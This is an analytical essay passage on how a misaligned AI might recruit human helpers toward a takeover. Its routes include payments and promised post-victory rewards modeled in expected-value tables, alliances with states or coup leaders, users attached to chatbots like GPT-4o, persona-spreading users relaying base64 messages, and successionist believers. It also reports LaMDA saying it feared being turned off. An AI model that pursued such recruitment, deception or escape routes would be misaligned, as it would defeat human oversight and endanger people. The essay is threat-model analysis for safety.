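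An AI employer also has to check work that it can't see. Of the 779 tasks in the May sample, 37 percent required a photo as proof, 27 percent a video and 31 percent evidence of the worker's identity. Of the 72 listings with an agent or bot label, 75 percent asked for physical work, compared with 45 percent of those with a human label. But the 72 listings came from only 20 client names, so YeckehZaare treats the difference as a hypothesis.

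In March 2026, an AI agent hired a man in Mexico to return a captured lobster to the sea. According to Antena 3's *A apărut platforma unde roboții angajează oameni*, which relies on reporting by Futurism, the agent couldn't interpret photos or videos, so the human operators supervising the job had to tell it what the images showed. The agent's system recorded a payment, but the man said he had received nothing for two days of work.

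RentAHuman has also tried longer jobs. Its Y Combinator company profile, *RentAHuman*, mentions an experiment with an AI-managed laundromat but gives no results. The evidence so far shows that many people will apply for small tasks on a site that advertises AI employers. We can infer much less from it about how many would commit a serious crime for an AI, which would carry risks that a $25 payment would not cover.

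### Promises of a reward after the takeover

An AI that couldn't afford to pay for serious crimes could promise a large reward once it had won. A helper who cared only about money would compare the possible gains with the possible punishment:

expected gain = W + (p × k × R) − (c × F)

*W* is the payment now and *R* is the promised reward. The helper thinks the AI will win with probability *p* and, if it wins, will keep its word with probability *k*. The chance of being caught is *c*, and *F* is the size of the penalty.

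Suppose an AI offers a data-center guard $20,000 now and $1 million after its victory, and promises the $1 million only to people who helped. The guard faces a 30 percent risk of a penalty worth $500,000 to him. If he gives the AI a 10 percent chance of winning and a 20 percent chance of keeping its word, his expected gain is

$20,000 + (0.1 × 0.2 × $1,000,000) − (0.3 × $500,000) = −$110,000.

At 90 percent and 50 percent, the same offer is worth $320,000 to him. The table separates the effects of the two beliefs.

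| Chance that the AI wins | Chance that it keeps its word | Expected value of the promise | Expected gain overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | $20,000 | −$110,000 |
| 10% | 50% | $50,000 | −$80,000 |
| 90% | 20% | $180,000 | $50,000 |
| 90% | 50% | $450,000 | $320,000 |

Expecting the AI to win therefore leads some people to help it, even if they don't much trust it. The guard breaks even when the two probabilities multiply to 13 percent. If he gives the AI only a 10 percent chance of winning, he should refuse even if he trusts it completely. In the first row of the table, the AI would have to pay him at least $130,000 in advance. In the last row, he would come out ahead without any advance payment.

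The formula probably understates this effect, because it assumes that the guard's risk of punishment is the same whoever wins. If the courts could punish him only if the AI lost, his expected gain at 90 percent and 50 percent would rise to $455,000. At 10 percent and 20 percent, he would still expect to lose $95,000.

An AI that promises rewards has to limit them to people who help, because one person, such as a guard, usually makes little difference to the outcome. If the AI promised everyone $1 million, the guard could stay at home and still collect the money. The AI would therefore need a record of who had helped, and investigators might find it.

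An AI's promises are least effective when it is weak and most needs them. Early on, few people would expect it to win, so it would have to rely on cash, deception or people with other motives. Later, each person who changed sides would make its victory look more likely and encourage others to follow. An AI would therefore have reason to exaggerate its strength, and a public demonstration that people could shut it down would make its promises less attractive.

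The guard also has little reason to trust the AI, since after winning it may need nothing from him and no court could make it pay. The Spanish broke their treaties with Cortés's allies. An AI might still keep its word if training had made it honest, or if it needed help from other people who were watching how it treated its first helpers.

Unlike the guard in the example, many real people would refuse at any price because they don't want the AI to rule, or because they fear prison more than they value an equally large gain. Others might help for less than the guard would if the AI promised safety for their families.

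### Alliances with factions and states

A government could offer an AI land, electricity and data centers without risking arrest by its own police. The government's main risk would be retaliation by other countries. It would also be better able than a guard to make the AI keep its promises, as long as it could still cut off the AI's electricity.

In an online discussion with the AI researcher Matthew Barnett, another commenter thought rogue AIs would quite likely try to ally with people, so a conflict might have humans and AIs on both sides. In his example, an AI escapes from OpenAI's servers and allies with North Korea. He regarded this as a technical failure, because OpenAI did not want its AI to escape and failed to prevent it.

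Barnett replied that an AI aligned with North Korea is aligned with someone its critics don't want it to serve, which is different from being misaligned in general. He expects AIs to have conflicts with each other, as humans do, with people on different sides. He thinks wars happen mainly because the institutions that keep the peace break down, and that groups with different values can live together peacefully while those institutions work.

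The commenter accepted that politics could solve the problem in principle, because the AI would have no group to ally with if people resolved all their conflicts. But he thought resolving them all might be much harder than solving the technical problem.

Neither man expected humanity to be united. Barnett's description fits an AI that really serves North Korea, because such an AI would be more like a stolen weapon than a new ruler. It fits less well if the AI wants only shelter and has goals that North Korea doesn't share. The alliance would then last only while it was useful to the AI, and North Korea might not know which kind of ally it had.

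*AI 2027*, a takeover scenario that Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, drew a reply from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. In a discussion of that reply, one participant questioned why misaligned AIs would make deals with each other instead of with a human group. One AI faction that sided with people could expose all the others. People can also use courts and contracts to make their offers credible, while AIs plotting to break the law have less reason to trust one another. The participant compared these AIs to revolutionaries who turn on each other after they win.

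Another participant favored offering AIs deals but doubted that this would reliably prevent a takeover, for three reasons. AIs much smarter than people and in use everywhere would probably find ways to communicate with each other. People seemed unlikely to offer them a large share of future resources. And once AIs were capable enough, people probably couldn't judge which AI faction was telling the truth. The AIs also might not need to trust each other's promises if they could arrange for each to have some bargaining power after the takeover.

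The first participant conceded that superintelligent AIs would eventually become good at making deals, while humans might not. But he said a few people could make an offer without all of humanity agreeing to it. Some AIs might also accept a small share of resources, if each additional unit was worth less to them than the last. The reply was that a few individuals could hardly give an AI lasting legal rights or real bargaining power without a government's support.

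Human disunity could help either humanity or a rogue AI. A government that can make a credible offer to an AI informer can also make one to a rogue AI, and its rivals may not learn which offer it made.

### Why a would-be dictator might have to trust an AI

A misaligned AI might increase its own influence by offering to help an ambitious politician or company head seize power. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how a small group could use obedient AI to seize power. But the group's leader may not know whether the AI is obedient.

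In an ordinary coup, the leader depends on soldiers and officials, who may refuse to take part. AI systems could do their work instead. But most people would oppose the coup, so he could recruit few people to oversee the AI. He might also train it to hide its loyalty to him and to pass safety audits, place it in the armed forces without proper safeguards, and follow its plans without fully understanding them. This would make it easier for the AI to hide goals of its own. By the time it could carry out the coup, it might also be able to take power for itself.

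In one online discussion of these risks, a participant suggested that if an AI could have kept power after a successful coup but handed it to the leader as instructed, its developers had probably succeeded in aligning it. Another participant doubted this, because an AI that had found it convenient to use people to take over a country might keep using them while it gained more power. He also thought that a society that failed to prevent a coup had probably neglected basic AI safety work too.

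The second argument is stronger, because both a loyal AI and a patient disloyal one would let the leader give speeches and sign laws. The first participant agreed that the AI might find it convenient for international politics to keep a leader who believed he was in charge. If the AI was almost certain to prevail eventually, people could reasonably call the result either a human takeover or an AI takeover. The leader would have no simple way to tell which it was, since testing the AI's obedience on something it cared about might cause it to remove him.

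### Bargains that could keep the peace

Deals between people and AIs don't have to lead to a takeover. Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs property and contract rights. They expect these rights to give both sides a reason to avoid war, because each small trade would benefit both and an attack would end the trading.

In 2025, another writer extended their two-player game to cover cases where people and AI already depend on each other. Each cell in the table gives illustrative payoffs, first for the humans and then for the AI.

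| Outcome | No ties (Salib and Goldstein) | Moderate ties | Deep ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both attack | 1,000 / 1,000 | 500 / 500 | 500 / 500 |
| Only humans attack | 5,000 / 0 | 3,000 / 0 | 2,000 / 0 |
| Only the AI attacks | 0 / 5,000 | 0 / 4,000 | 0 / 3,000 |
| Neither attacks | 3,000 / 3,000 | 3,500 / 3,500 | 4,000 / 4,000 |

With moderate ties, the AI helps run supply chains and power grids, but people still control the power plants and data centers. Humans would now prefer peace if they could count on it. But whatever humans do, the AI still does better by attacking, so humans who understand this will attack too.

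When the AI and humans have deep ties, the AI relies on human workers to maintain its data centers, build new ones and extract raw materials. Peace is then stable if each side trusts the other enough. With these payoffs, the AI does better to keep the peace than to go to war only if it thinks the chance of a human attack is below two-thirds. Humans do better to keep the peace only if they think the chance of an AI attack is below 80 percent.

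Trade alone might therefore not provide enough protection, and that protection might not last. Salib and Goldstein's model applies to an AI that is neither clearly worse than the best humans at many tasks nor incomprehensibly better at everything. An AI that built robots to run its power plants and data centers would lose much of its reason to keep trading with people. The models also assume a single round of choices. Repeated dealings would make peace easier to sustain, because a side that was betrayed could punish the other later, but only if it survived the attack.

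Property rights for AIs could also make helpers easier to recruit. An AI with a lawful income could rent buildings and employ staff without a front company, and people who did lawful work for it would risk no penalty. But the same rights would let it get much of what it wanted without a conspiracy. They would also give its workers enforceable contracts, as long as human courts still had power over the AI.

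## Emotional attachment and belief in AI sentience as motives

Some people might help an AI without reward because they love it or because they think people are mistreating it. The first motive, attachment, is affection for a particular system, such as a companion chatbot the user knows well. The second, belief in AI sentience, is the belief that an AI has feelings and can suffer, so that confining or deleting it may wrong it. A person can have either motive without the other. For example, a user can miss a discontinued chatbot without thinking it ever felt anything, and someone else can worry about the suffering of AI systems they have never used. Neither motive implies successionism, the view that it would be acceptable or good for AI to replace humanity.

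The two motives would lead people to help different AIs. A user attached to one system may feel nothing for its successor, while someone who believes AIs are sentient might help any system that seemed to suffer. They may even disagree about the same system, since a user who misses her companion wants it to answer her messages again, but someone who sees it as a captive might object to that work. Good evidence that the system feels nothing should change the believer's mind, but the attached user could accept it and still miss her companion.

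### Blake Lemoine and LaMDA

Google engineer Blake Lemoine is the best-known person to have acted on a belief in AI sentience. In autumn 2021 he began chatting with LaMDA, Google's chatbot system, to test whether it produced discriminatory or hateful language. *Blake Lemoine on the ethical implications of Google's 'sentient' AI* (Waite, 2022) reports that LaMDA told him during this work that it was sentient. Lemoine gave Google transcripts of nine conversations and a written argument that LaMDA was sentient. *LaMDA Comes Alive?* recounts that in one of these conversations, the chatbot called itself a person, discussed its rights and said it feared being turned off.

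Google rejected the claim and put Lemoine on leave in June 2022, saying he had broken confidentiality by hiring a lawyer for LaMDA and speaking to a member of the US House of Representatives. Lemoine denied hiring the lawyer. *Google's suspended AI engineer corrects the record* (Lodewick, 2022) reports his claim that LaMDA had asked for a lawyer and that he had only invited one to his house, where LaMDA "chose to retain his services". He also said Google had sent a cease-and-desist letter once the lawyer began making filings, which Google denied. Lemoine told Christian, in *Better Call HAL*, that the lawyer then backed off for fear of being disbarred. The lawyer gave almost no interviews, so this part of the story rests on Lemoine's word.

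By the end of July, Google had fired him. In an interview reported by Fortune (2022), he complained that LaMDA held discriminatory views about some races and religions. He criticized its opinions but still defended its right to a lawyer, which suggests that his belief in its personhood mattered more to him than admiration for it.

Lemoine was an insider who knew that he was dealing with an AI, and he lost his job for trying to help it. But LaMDA's request for a lawyer is weak evidence that it wanted anything, since a model trained on human writing can produce a plea for freedom as easily as a poem. He also tried to help by involving a lawyer and a politician and attracting a great deal of publicity, which would have ruined any plan that depended on secrecy.

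### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

Attachment has moved far more people to act. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and removed it from ChatGPT on August 7, 2025, the day it launched GPT-5. Users protested, and within days the company restored the model for paying customers. OpenAI (2026) later explained that some users had needed more time to move their work to a newer model and had preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth. The same announcement, dated January 29, 2026, said that GPT-4o would be retired from ChatGPT on February 13 because only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day. Users protested again, but OpenAI retired the model anyway. Business customers could keep using it in their customized chatbots until April 3, according to OpenAI's help page, *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

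*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined the first wave of protest through 1,482 English-language posts with the hashtag #keep4o, which 381 accounts published on X between August 6 and 14, 2025. Two researchers read every post. About 27 percent of the posts expressed attachment, for example by mourning a friend or praising the model's "soul". About 13 percent described dependence on GPT-4o for work or other practical tasks, and 6 percent expressed both. One user, who had a companion called Rui, wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Such language shows strong feeling, but a user can speak of a model's soul or death without literally believing that it was alive.

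Lai also found that 27.7 percent of posts that mentioned losing the choice of model used the language of rights, compared with 14.9 percent of other posts. The share reached 51.6 percent in posts with the strongest wording, such as "forced" or "imposed", but there were only 31 of those. Lai found no clear link between complaints about choice and expressions of grief. If losing the choice caused the demands for rights, a company could reduce organized protest by letting users keep an old model for longer, though they might still grieve when it was withdrawn. Lai's data can't establish that cause, and they leave out people who were upset but didn't post.

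The largest study, Wu's *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), also covers the second wave. Wu collected 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026 and used another OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini, to sort them into categories. A post could belong to more than one category.

| What the post contained | Share |
|---|---|
| **Reasons for keeping GPT-4o** (22,879 posts) | |
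| Trust or a continuing relationship | 37% |
| Its style and the quality of its replies | 31% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29% |
| No equivalent replacement | 28% |
| **Demands** (27,560 posts) | |
| OpenAI should explain itself or take responsibility | 46% |
| Restore or maintain access | 42% |
| Rights and welfare of people, users or AI | 12% |
| Preserve the model or let people run it themselves | 4% |

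Because the rights and welfare category covers both people and AI systems, demands on behalf of AI probably made up less than 12 percent. That suggests belief in AI sentience played a smaller part in the campaign than attachment did, though Wu had not yet tested how reliably the model classified the demands. The figures also count posts rather than accounts, and the average account wrote about ten posts.

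*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) suggests interpreting the campaign as grief over a lost attachment rather than a rational assessment of lost capability. Given Lai's and Wu's results, that interpretation is too simple. A designer who has spent months adapting her work to one model has a practical complaint when that model disappears, even if she is also sad.

The *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) gives the campaigners' own account of their motives. They demanded that OpenAI bring back GPT-4o, apologize and release the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. They accused the company of breaking promises about how long the model would last, called GPT-4o an accessibility aid for disabled and neurodivergent people, and rejected the label "unhealthy attachment". In their survey of 604 people, 47 percent of those who used the model for accessibility said their therapists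 viewed this positively. But the campaigners ran the survey themselves, so it probably overrepresents people who had done well with GPT-4o.

They also wrongly claimed Lai had shown that users were twice as likely to join the protest after losing the choice of model. Every post in Lai's sample already came from the protest, so the sample couldn't be used to measure how likely users were to join.

The users who campaigned to keep GPT-4o argued mostly about harm to users and said little about harm to the model. They also complained that OpenAI had instructed GPT-4o to present the switch to its successor as positive, safe and beneficial. If it did, these users were defending GPT-4o while its responses favored the switch, and their campaign did not depend on the model generating requests for help.

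### How far supporters went

The campaign's later months give a rough idea of how many people did more than use the model. IT之家's *下架 8 个月，GPT-4o 的拯救行动居然还在继续*, a Chinese article from October 2026, counted petition signatures and described a vigil outside OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco, where people carried signs and several hundred paper cranes. The first row of the table multiplies OpenAI's 0.1 percent by the campaigners' figure of about 800 million ChatGPT users. The campaigners called that percentage misleading because most of those users had the free version and could not choose GPT-4o.

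| What people did | How many |
|---|---|
| Chose GPT-4o on a typical day in January 2026 | About 800,000 people |
| Signed the main petition | 23,930 people |
| Posted on X with #keep4o by March 2026 | 6,270 accounts |
| Signed a petition to release the weights | 472 people |
| Attended the vigil on February 28, 2026 | Just over 30 people |

The main petition drew about 800 signatures for every person at the vigil. The effort of attending is only one reason for the difference, since most supporters presumably lived far from San Francisco. The petition for the weights was as easy to sign as the main one, so its small total has more to do with publicity or with what people wanted. Even so, the number of signatures is weak evidence of how many people would take a risk for the model.

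Those who stayed asked for less in July 2026, when a coalition led by an Austrian digital-rights group called on OpenAI to publish the weights of the March 2025 version, or at least promise not to delete them. OpenAI had not responded as of October, according to IT之家.

### Users who spread chatbot personas

Some users acted in ways that might help an AI with a plan more than a petition would. Lopez (2025), in *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, describes people who believed they had "awakened" a persona with its own name and personality in their chatbot. The chatbot was usually GPT-4o, and most cases began around April 2025. These users typically introduced the persona on Reddit and posted its manifestos. Over time, the persona's writing displaced their own.

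Many then began a project. Some shared "seeds", prompts intended to bring out similar personas in other people's chatbots. Others made "spores", files for recreating a particular persona later, perhaps on another company's model. Some campaigned for AI rights or published texts they hoped would end up in the training data of future models. Users also carried messages between chatbots. In one exchange, the chatbots switched to base64, a text encoding that people can't read without decoding it, and Lopez presumes the users no longer knew what they were passing on.

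An AI trying to survive a shutdown could use people who copy its instructions to new places and deliver messages they can't read. Lopez found personas that wrote plans for replacing human civilization, but she calls these plans very silly and unrealistic. She thinks the personas most likely stumbled on habits that helped them spread, without a deliberate plan.

Lopez gathered her cases by hand from hundreds, possibly thousands, of accounts, mostly on Reddit. This method is better for discovering a pattern than for measuring it, because people who keep their personas private wouldn't appear in her search and she had no comparison group of ordinary users. Her list of warning signs, which includes heavy cannabis use, mental illness and an interest in mysticism, is therefore an impression. She also found few transcripts, so readers usually can't tell whether the chatbot or the user suggested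 a project. In the transcripts she did find, users had often started with a seed that asked for an awakening.

One commenter objected that Lopez's comparison with parasites ignored what the users believed. People who think a persona is a suffering mind may see their posts as humanitarian aid, which would make them misguided altruists instead of infected hosts. Lopez agreed that many acted from altruism and curiosity, but thought the AI had also encouraged an inflated sense of their own importance. She added that a persona could be parasitic whatever its user's motives.

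Another commenter pointed out that claims of sentience can spread online whether or not they are true, because a persona that says it is suffering will get more help copying itself than one that says it feels nothing.

*Persona Parasitology*, a later post, notes that the parasite comparison had mostly been used descriptively and asks what it would predict. Explanations based on users' beliefs and attachments also make predictions. If belief keeps people helping, they should stop when they catch the AI deceiving them, and Lopez reports that a lie "too blatant" was the most common reason for recovery. If attachment to one model matters, removing that model should weaken the whole pattern. Activity fell noticeably in August 2025, and Lopez thinks OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o was probably the cause. Both observations come from the same informal search, so they are only suggestive.

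### From protest to helping a takeover

Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky treat the GPT-4o protests as a warning. In *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they list asking users for help as one way an AI could act in the physical world. They argue that GPT-4o was only flattering people by reflex, yet users protested in large numbers when OpenAI switched it off, and that a smart AI trying to win supporters could do much better.

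The first protest kept GPT-4o in ChatGPT for another six months, which could be long enough for a power-seeking AI to copy itself elsewhere. But OpenAI could restore the model easily, and doing so pleased paying customers. The company would have had much stronger reasons to refuse if it had thought GPT-4o was trying to escape, and many of the protesters might then have changed sides.

The argument's main weakness is that lawful consumer protest requires very little of people. They campaign for all kinds of discontinued products. In November 2026, the petition *Keep ChatGPT Standard Voice Mode & All 9 Voices Permanent* (2026) asked OpenAI to preserve an older voice feature because customers relied on it for work, education and accessibility. Signing such a petition doesn't suggest that someone would hide a stolen model or lie to the police.

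There is less evidence that people will make larger sacrifices to help an AI. Lemoine lost his job, but he is only one person, and his offense was breaching confidentiality. Romance scams show that people can sacrifice a lot out of affection, but the victims think they are dealing with a human. *The alignment problem is upstream of the model*, an essay written with AI assistance, alleges that users sent OpenAI employees death threats in GPT-4o's words. The essay credits Lopez with establishing the facts about these users, but her post describes no such threats, so the allegation needs better evidence before it can count as a case of illegal help.

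Soares and Yudkowsky could reply that nobody has yet seen a capable AI try to recruit its users. As far as anyone knows, GPT-4o never asked its users to do anything illegal as part of a plan. An AI with a plan could begin by asking for small favors and make larger requests only of the people who kept agreeing. The protests over GPT-4o show that attachment can be common and strong, but they don't show how many people would go from doing a small favor to committing a crime.

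The abilities of those people would matter as much as their number. A devoted user can post and sign petitions, but an engineer with access to the model's weights could copy them. The engineer's motive would also affect how useful he was to the AI. An engineer who thinks an AI is being treated unjustly has a reason to say so publicly, as Lemoine did, which warns the developer, while one who only wants to keep a companion might be content with a secret copy. Attachment may therefore be a more dangerous motive in an insider than a belief that the AI is being wronged.

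Publishing the weights is the campaign demand that would help a misaligned AI most, because no company could then shut down every copy. The July coalition argued that this would be safe for GPT-4o, which OpenAI had rated low-risk in 2024 for cybersecurity, biological threats and autonomy. That argument is reasonable for an old model. But if users became equally attached to a much more capable model and asked for its weights to be published, doing so would be just as dangerous whether they asked out of love or to help it escape.

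### When defending an AI may be right

A moral patient is a being, such as a dog, whose interests matter for its own sake. If some AI systems are moral patients, the people who defend them may be right, and it would be unjust to treat those people as future collaborators in an AI takeover.

Lopez takes this possibility seriously even though she thinks most of the personas harm their users. She estimates that people started about 15.8 billion chats with GPT-4o between April 1 and August 7, 2025:

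190 million daily users × 65% using GPT-4o × 128 days ≈ 15.8 billion.

If each chat had only a 0.01 percent claim to personhood, she argues, together they could be the moral equivalent of about 1.58 million people. The 0.01 percent is a guess, and the calculation counts every chat as a possible person, even a request for a recipe. The chances are also unlikely to be independent. If GPT-4o's design made personhood impossible, the number would be zero regardless of how many chats there were. Still, even a small chance of harm on that scale could justify modest precautions.

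Many precautions would give an AI no power. A developer can store a retired model's weights instead of deleting them, and a stored model that nobody runs can't do anything. OpenAI could meet the July coalition's request not to delete GPT-4o by keeping the weights locked away. After reading messages in which chatbots endorsed non-violence, Lopez began an encrypted archive of spores to return what she called a gesture of goodwill. But she also recommends that AI companies remove the personas' quasi-religious writings from the training data for new models.

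The conflict is harder to avoid when the interest is freedom from human control. In an online discussion of Lopez's post, one participant opposed research on corrigibility, an AI's tendency to let people correct it or shut it down, arguing that OpenAI would use the research to make its systems "more slavelike". Someone who acted on that view could weaken the safeguards against a takeover without wanting one.

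An AI's moral status would not by itself settle whether to release it. Governments quarantine people with dangerous infections and imprison violent criminals, even though these people are moral patients. An AI could be both capable of suffering and misaligned, so someone can consistently support a serious investigation into whether a system suffers while refusing to let it control its own servers.

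Such an investigation could not rely on the system's word, because an AI that wanted power would have reason to claim to be suffering whether or not it was. Dismissing every claim would also be wrong, since some might be true. An independent body that could examine a system without releasing it would give employees somewhere to take their concerns. When Google rejected Lemoine's argument, he went to a member of Congress and the press. An engineer who thought nobody would listen might copy the model instead.

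## People who think AI should replace or rule humanity

Some people think AI should replace humanity, or at least govern it. Learning that an AI wanted power might not put them off, so they could become its willing allies. By contrast, an engineer who copies a model because he thinks its developer is mistreating it may still want people to run the world. The best-known advocates of AI replacing or ruling humanity generally reject violence, however, and they don't ask anyone to help a misaligned AI.

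Four positions are easy to confuse:

| Position | Main claim | Must people disappear? | Must AI rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worthy successor | A good enough AI should inherit the future | No, but they might | Yes |
| AI government | AI would make better decisions than human leaders | No | Yes, perhaps together with people |
| Acceleration | Technological progress matters more than keeping people in control | No | No, but it might |
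| Human extinction | It would be better if there were no people | Yes | No |

Someone can hold several of these views at once, but they don't always go together. A person who wants AI to govern may want it for people's benefit, and a person who favors human extinction may have no interest in AI.

### Worthy successors

The AI researcher Hugo de Garis was an early writer on the subject. In *The 21st. Century Artilect* (1990), he predicted that brain-like computers would lead to the main global political issue of the 21st century. A later paper, *The Artilect War*, names the sides in a conflict over "artilects", machines with godlike intelligence. "Cosmists" want to build them, while "Terrans" want to prevent this because artilects might decide to wipe people out. A third group, the "Cyborgs", want to become artilects by adding to their own brains.

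De Garis gives the Cosmists several reasons for building artilects. Human lives are tiny compared with the universe, which artilects could explore and understand. Building them would also satisfy a religious impulse in people who reject traditional religion, and humanity would serve as a "stepping stone to the creation of a higher form of being". He adds that curiosity, commerce and military rivalry will push people to build artilects. These pressures would make artilects hard to stop, but they don't show that anyone should want them.

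De Garis predicts a war that kills billions. In his account, the Terrans strike first because they expect to lose once artilects exist, and the Cosmists have also prepared weapons. He gets the death toll by extending a graph of deaths in earlier wars, which is very weak evidence. He calls himself highly ambivalent about building artilects, although at the time he was directing a project to build an artificial brain. His Cosmists accept a risk that people will be exterminated, but this isn't their aim.

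Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, expects AI to succeed humanity and thinks people should welcome it. In the abstract of a talk called *The future of AI*, he presents AI as an "inevitable next big step" in the history of the universe. He gave his reasoning in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, published as *Richard Sutton*:

- Humanity has no single authority or shared view of how to run the world.
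- Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
- They will not stop at the human level.
- Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

Sutton concludes that AI, or people enhanced by it, will inevitably take over from humans as they are now. The last step of his argument, from intelligence to power, is the weakest, because intelligence helps in gaining power but the most intelligent people rarely run countries. Even if succession were inevitable, that would not make it good or determine how soon it should happen.

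According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he also thinks it would be unethical to treat powerful AI systems as slaves. In the University of Alberta's *Unexpected insights from an AI rock star*, he describes the pursuit of AI as "the natural continuation of what humans are".

Sutton rejects central control of AI. NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* reports that he sees many calls for safety as really calls for such control. He prefers "decentralized cooperation", in which people or machines pursue different goals to their mutual benefit, as BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against "centralized control" of AI regulation based on fear* explains. By that standard, he should also object to an AI that seized power for itself.

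Daniel Faggella, who runs an AI research firm, sets a higher bar for a successor than power alone. In his interview series, which includes an episode called *Richard Sutton*, he asks "what's after man" and how people should define and create a "worthy successor". In *Inside the symposium where AI researchers debate creating humanity's 'worthy successor'*, Samuel describes this successor as an AI so advanced that humanity would willingly give it control.

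Faggella also supports some regulation, or "the right amount of it", according to TechTarget's *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans*. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites him as a successionist who explicitly opposes human torment and destruction but is open to digital beings replacing humanity as we know it. It is unclear how compatible those two views are, because people could die out peacefully over many generations or change into something else, but an AI with the power to replace them might not wait for that.

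### The church that wanted AI to rule

Anthony Levandowski, an engineer who helped found Google's self-driving car program, registered a church called Way of the Future in 2015. The Revealer's *The Churches of Artificial Intelligence* quotes its mission to "develop and promote the realization of a Godhead based on artificial intelligence" and to help improve society by worshipping it. On its website, quoted by the Christian podcast Love's Last Call, the church promised a "peaceful and respectful transition" after which humans and machines would run the world together, so humans would have kept some part in governing.

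The church did very little. Tax records showed no activities, assets, revenue or expenses between 2015 and 2017, according to The Revealer, and the church never had a place of worship. Axios' *Anthony Levandowski's Church of AI has shut down* (2021) reports that it was legally dissolved at the end of 2020 and gave its $175,172 to a civil-rights legal fund. Levandowski revived it in 2023 and claimed "a couple thousand people" as its congregation. The Revealer found only a Reddit group with 342 members, and could not tell whether he had approved it.

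Levandowski was also an insider at Google, which accused him of downloading 14,000 confidential files. He later pleaded guilty to stealing trade secrets. Although he founded an AI church, commercial ambition is the more likely explanation for his crime. The lawsuit was about self-driving cars, a business in which he had made a fortune, and had nothing to do with putting an AI in charge of the world.

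Webb Keane, an anthropologist whom The Revealer interviewed, was troubled that Levandowski had made himself the AI god's messenger and had hinted at consequences for people who opposed the church. A human messenger could claim an AI's authority for his own purposes. An AI could also use such a person to give orders that his followers would accept more readily from him than from the AI.

### Effective accelerationism

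Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a movement for faster technological progress and less regulation. It began online in 2022, and *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (Beff Jezos and bayeslord, 2022) is an early statement of its ideas. "Beff Jezos" is the pseudonym of Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who founded a computing company. In *Accelerate or Die! Guillaume Verdon and the e/acc Movement*, Lonsdale presents the movement as a response to people who are pessimistic about growth and technology.

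*Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* argues from physics that the universe favors arrangements of matter that capture more energy and use it up faster. It claims that life does this, that intelligence helps life do it better, and that markets are a form of intelligence that finds new resources. It concludes that people should let markets experiment and speed the process up, because governments can't predict such a complicated system well enough to control it.

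The founders declare "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life", and think that intelligence must move into machines to spread to the stars. They also dismiss the fear that unconscious machines might replace conscious beings, claiming without evidence that conscious beings would have an evolutionary advantage. If they are wrong, a future they consider a success could contain no conscious beings.

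One reader replied with a story about a doctor who refuses to treat a woman's cancer because the "will of the universe" is that her body should feed other living things. The objection is sound, because even a real physical tendency doesn't determine what anyone ought to do.

Many supporters of acceleration don't want AI to take over. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made himself the movement's spokesman in 2023 with "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", according to RealClearBooks' *Superhuman Fantasies* (2026). In it, he writes that people will always be "the masters of technology, not mastered by technology". In Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good*, another supporter calls himself "more moderate in practice".

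The older word "accelerationism" also has a violent meaning. Xenogothic's *Nowhere Fast* (2023) describes how white supremacists adopted it for a terrorist strategy of worsening social conflict. Effective accelerationists do not share that strategy, and their demands, such as deregulation, can be met through ordinary politics.

### People who want humanity to end

The philosopher David Benatar argues in *Better Never to Have Been* (2006) that coming into existence is always a harm. He concludes that it would be better if people stopped having children and humanity died out. The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, whose motto is "May we live long and die out", reaches a similar conclusion for the sake of other species.

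Neither the antinatalist nor the environmentalist case for human extinction requires an AI. Benatar objects to extinction by killing, which he distinguishes from extinction because people choose not to have children. His reasoning also applies to any being that can suffer, so he would think an AI that replaced humanity with trillions of conscious machines had made matters much worse. An environmentalist would have similar reason to refuse to help an AI that planned to cover the planet with factories.

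### The UK government's "natural successors"

In 2023 the UK government prepared the *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper* for its AI Safety Summit, but said the paper did not represent government policy. The paper explains that an AI could reduce human control only if it had both the disposition and the ability to do so. The disposition might come from unintended goals or from a "bad actor" who gave the AI an objective such as self-preservation.

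The paper then mentions terrorists and people who believe that advanced AI systems are "natural successors to humanity". It adds that bad actors might dismantle any safeguards. A note on the successor belief cites Sutton's 2023 talk "AI Succession", an article on accelerationism, and effective accelerationism itself.

The phrase "AI sympathizers" comes from Gizmodo's *Advanced AI Could Try to Undermine Human Control*, which says they or terrorists might give an AI the goal of self-preservation. The passage in the government's paper is more cautious. It says that people with these beliefs exist, but doesn't estimate how many or give a case in which one of them released an AI. It mentions them between terrorists and the removal of safeguards, which implies a danger that Sutton's published views don't support.

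### From conviction to help

A belief that AI should replace or rule humanity does not by itself make someone a helper. To help a particular AI for that reason, they would also have to believe three things:

- This AI is the right successor or ruler.
- It is permissible to help it, even against other people's wishes.
- It needs their help.

Faggella's followers would have good reason to stop at the first step, because a misaligned AI could be very capable without being worthy. A commenter on *Alignment and succession*, an online essay about successionism, did not rule out succession entirely but urged people to think very carefully before making irreversible changes. Someone this cautious would want to examine an AI for years, and would have reason to distrust it if it secretly asked for help.

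But an AI could pretend to be worthy. A successionist engineer might willingly help an AI that she knew wanted power, but be deceived about its values and what it would do afterwards. Her demanding standard would protect her only if she could test those values. An AI could also target people who already believe that AI deserves to win, and tell each of them what they hope to hear.

Most people who want a peaceful or voluntary transition would stop at the second step. Sutton's cooperation between independent parties and Levandowski's "respectful transition" both rule out a secret seizure of power. A successionist could still decide that the stakes were too high for ordinary rules to apply, or that people were wronging the AI by confining it. That person would disagree with Sutton mainly about methods.

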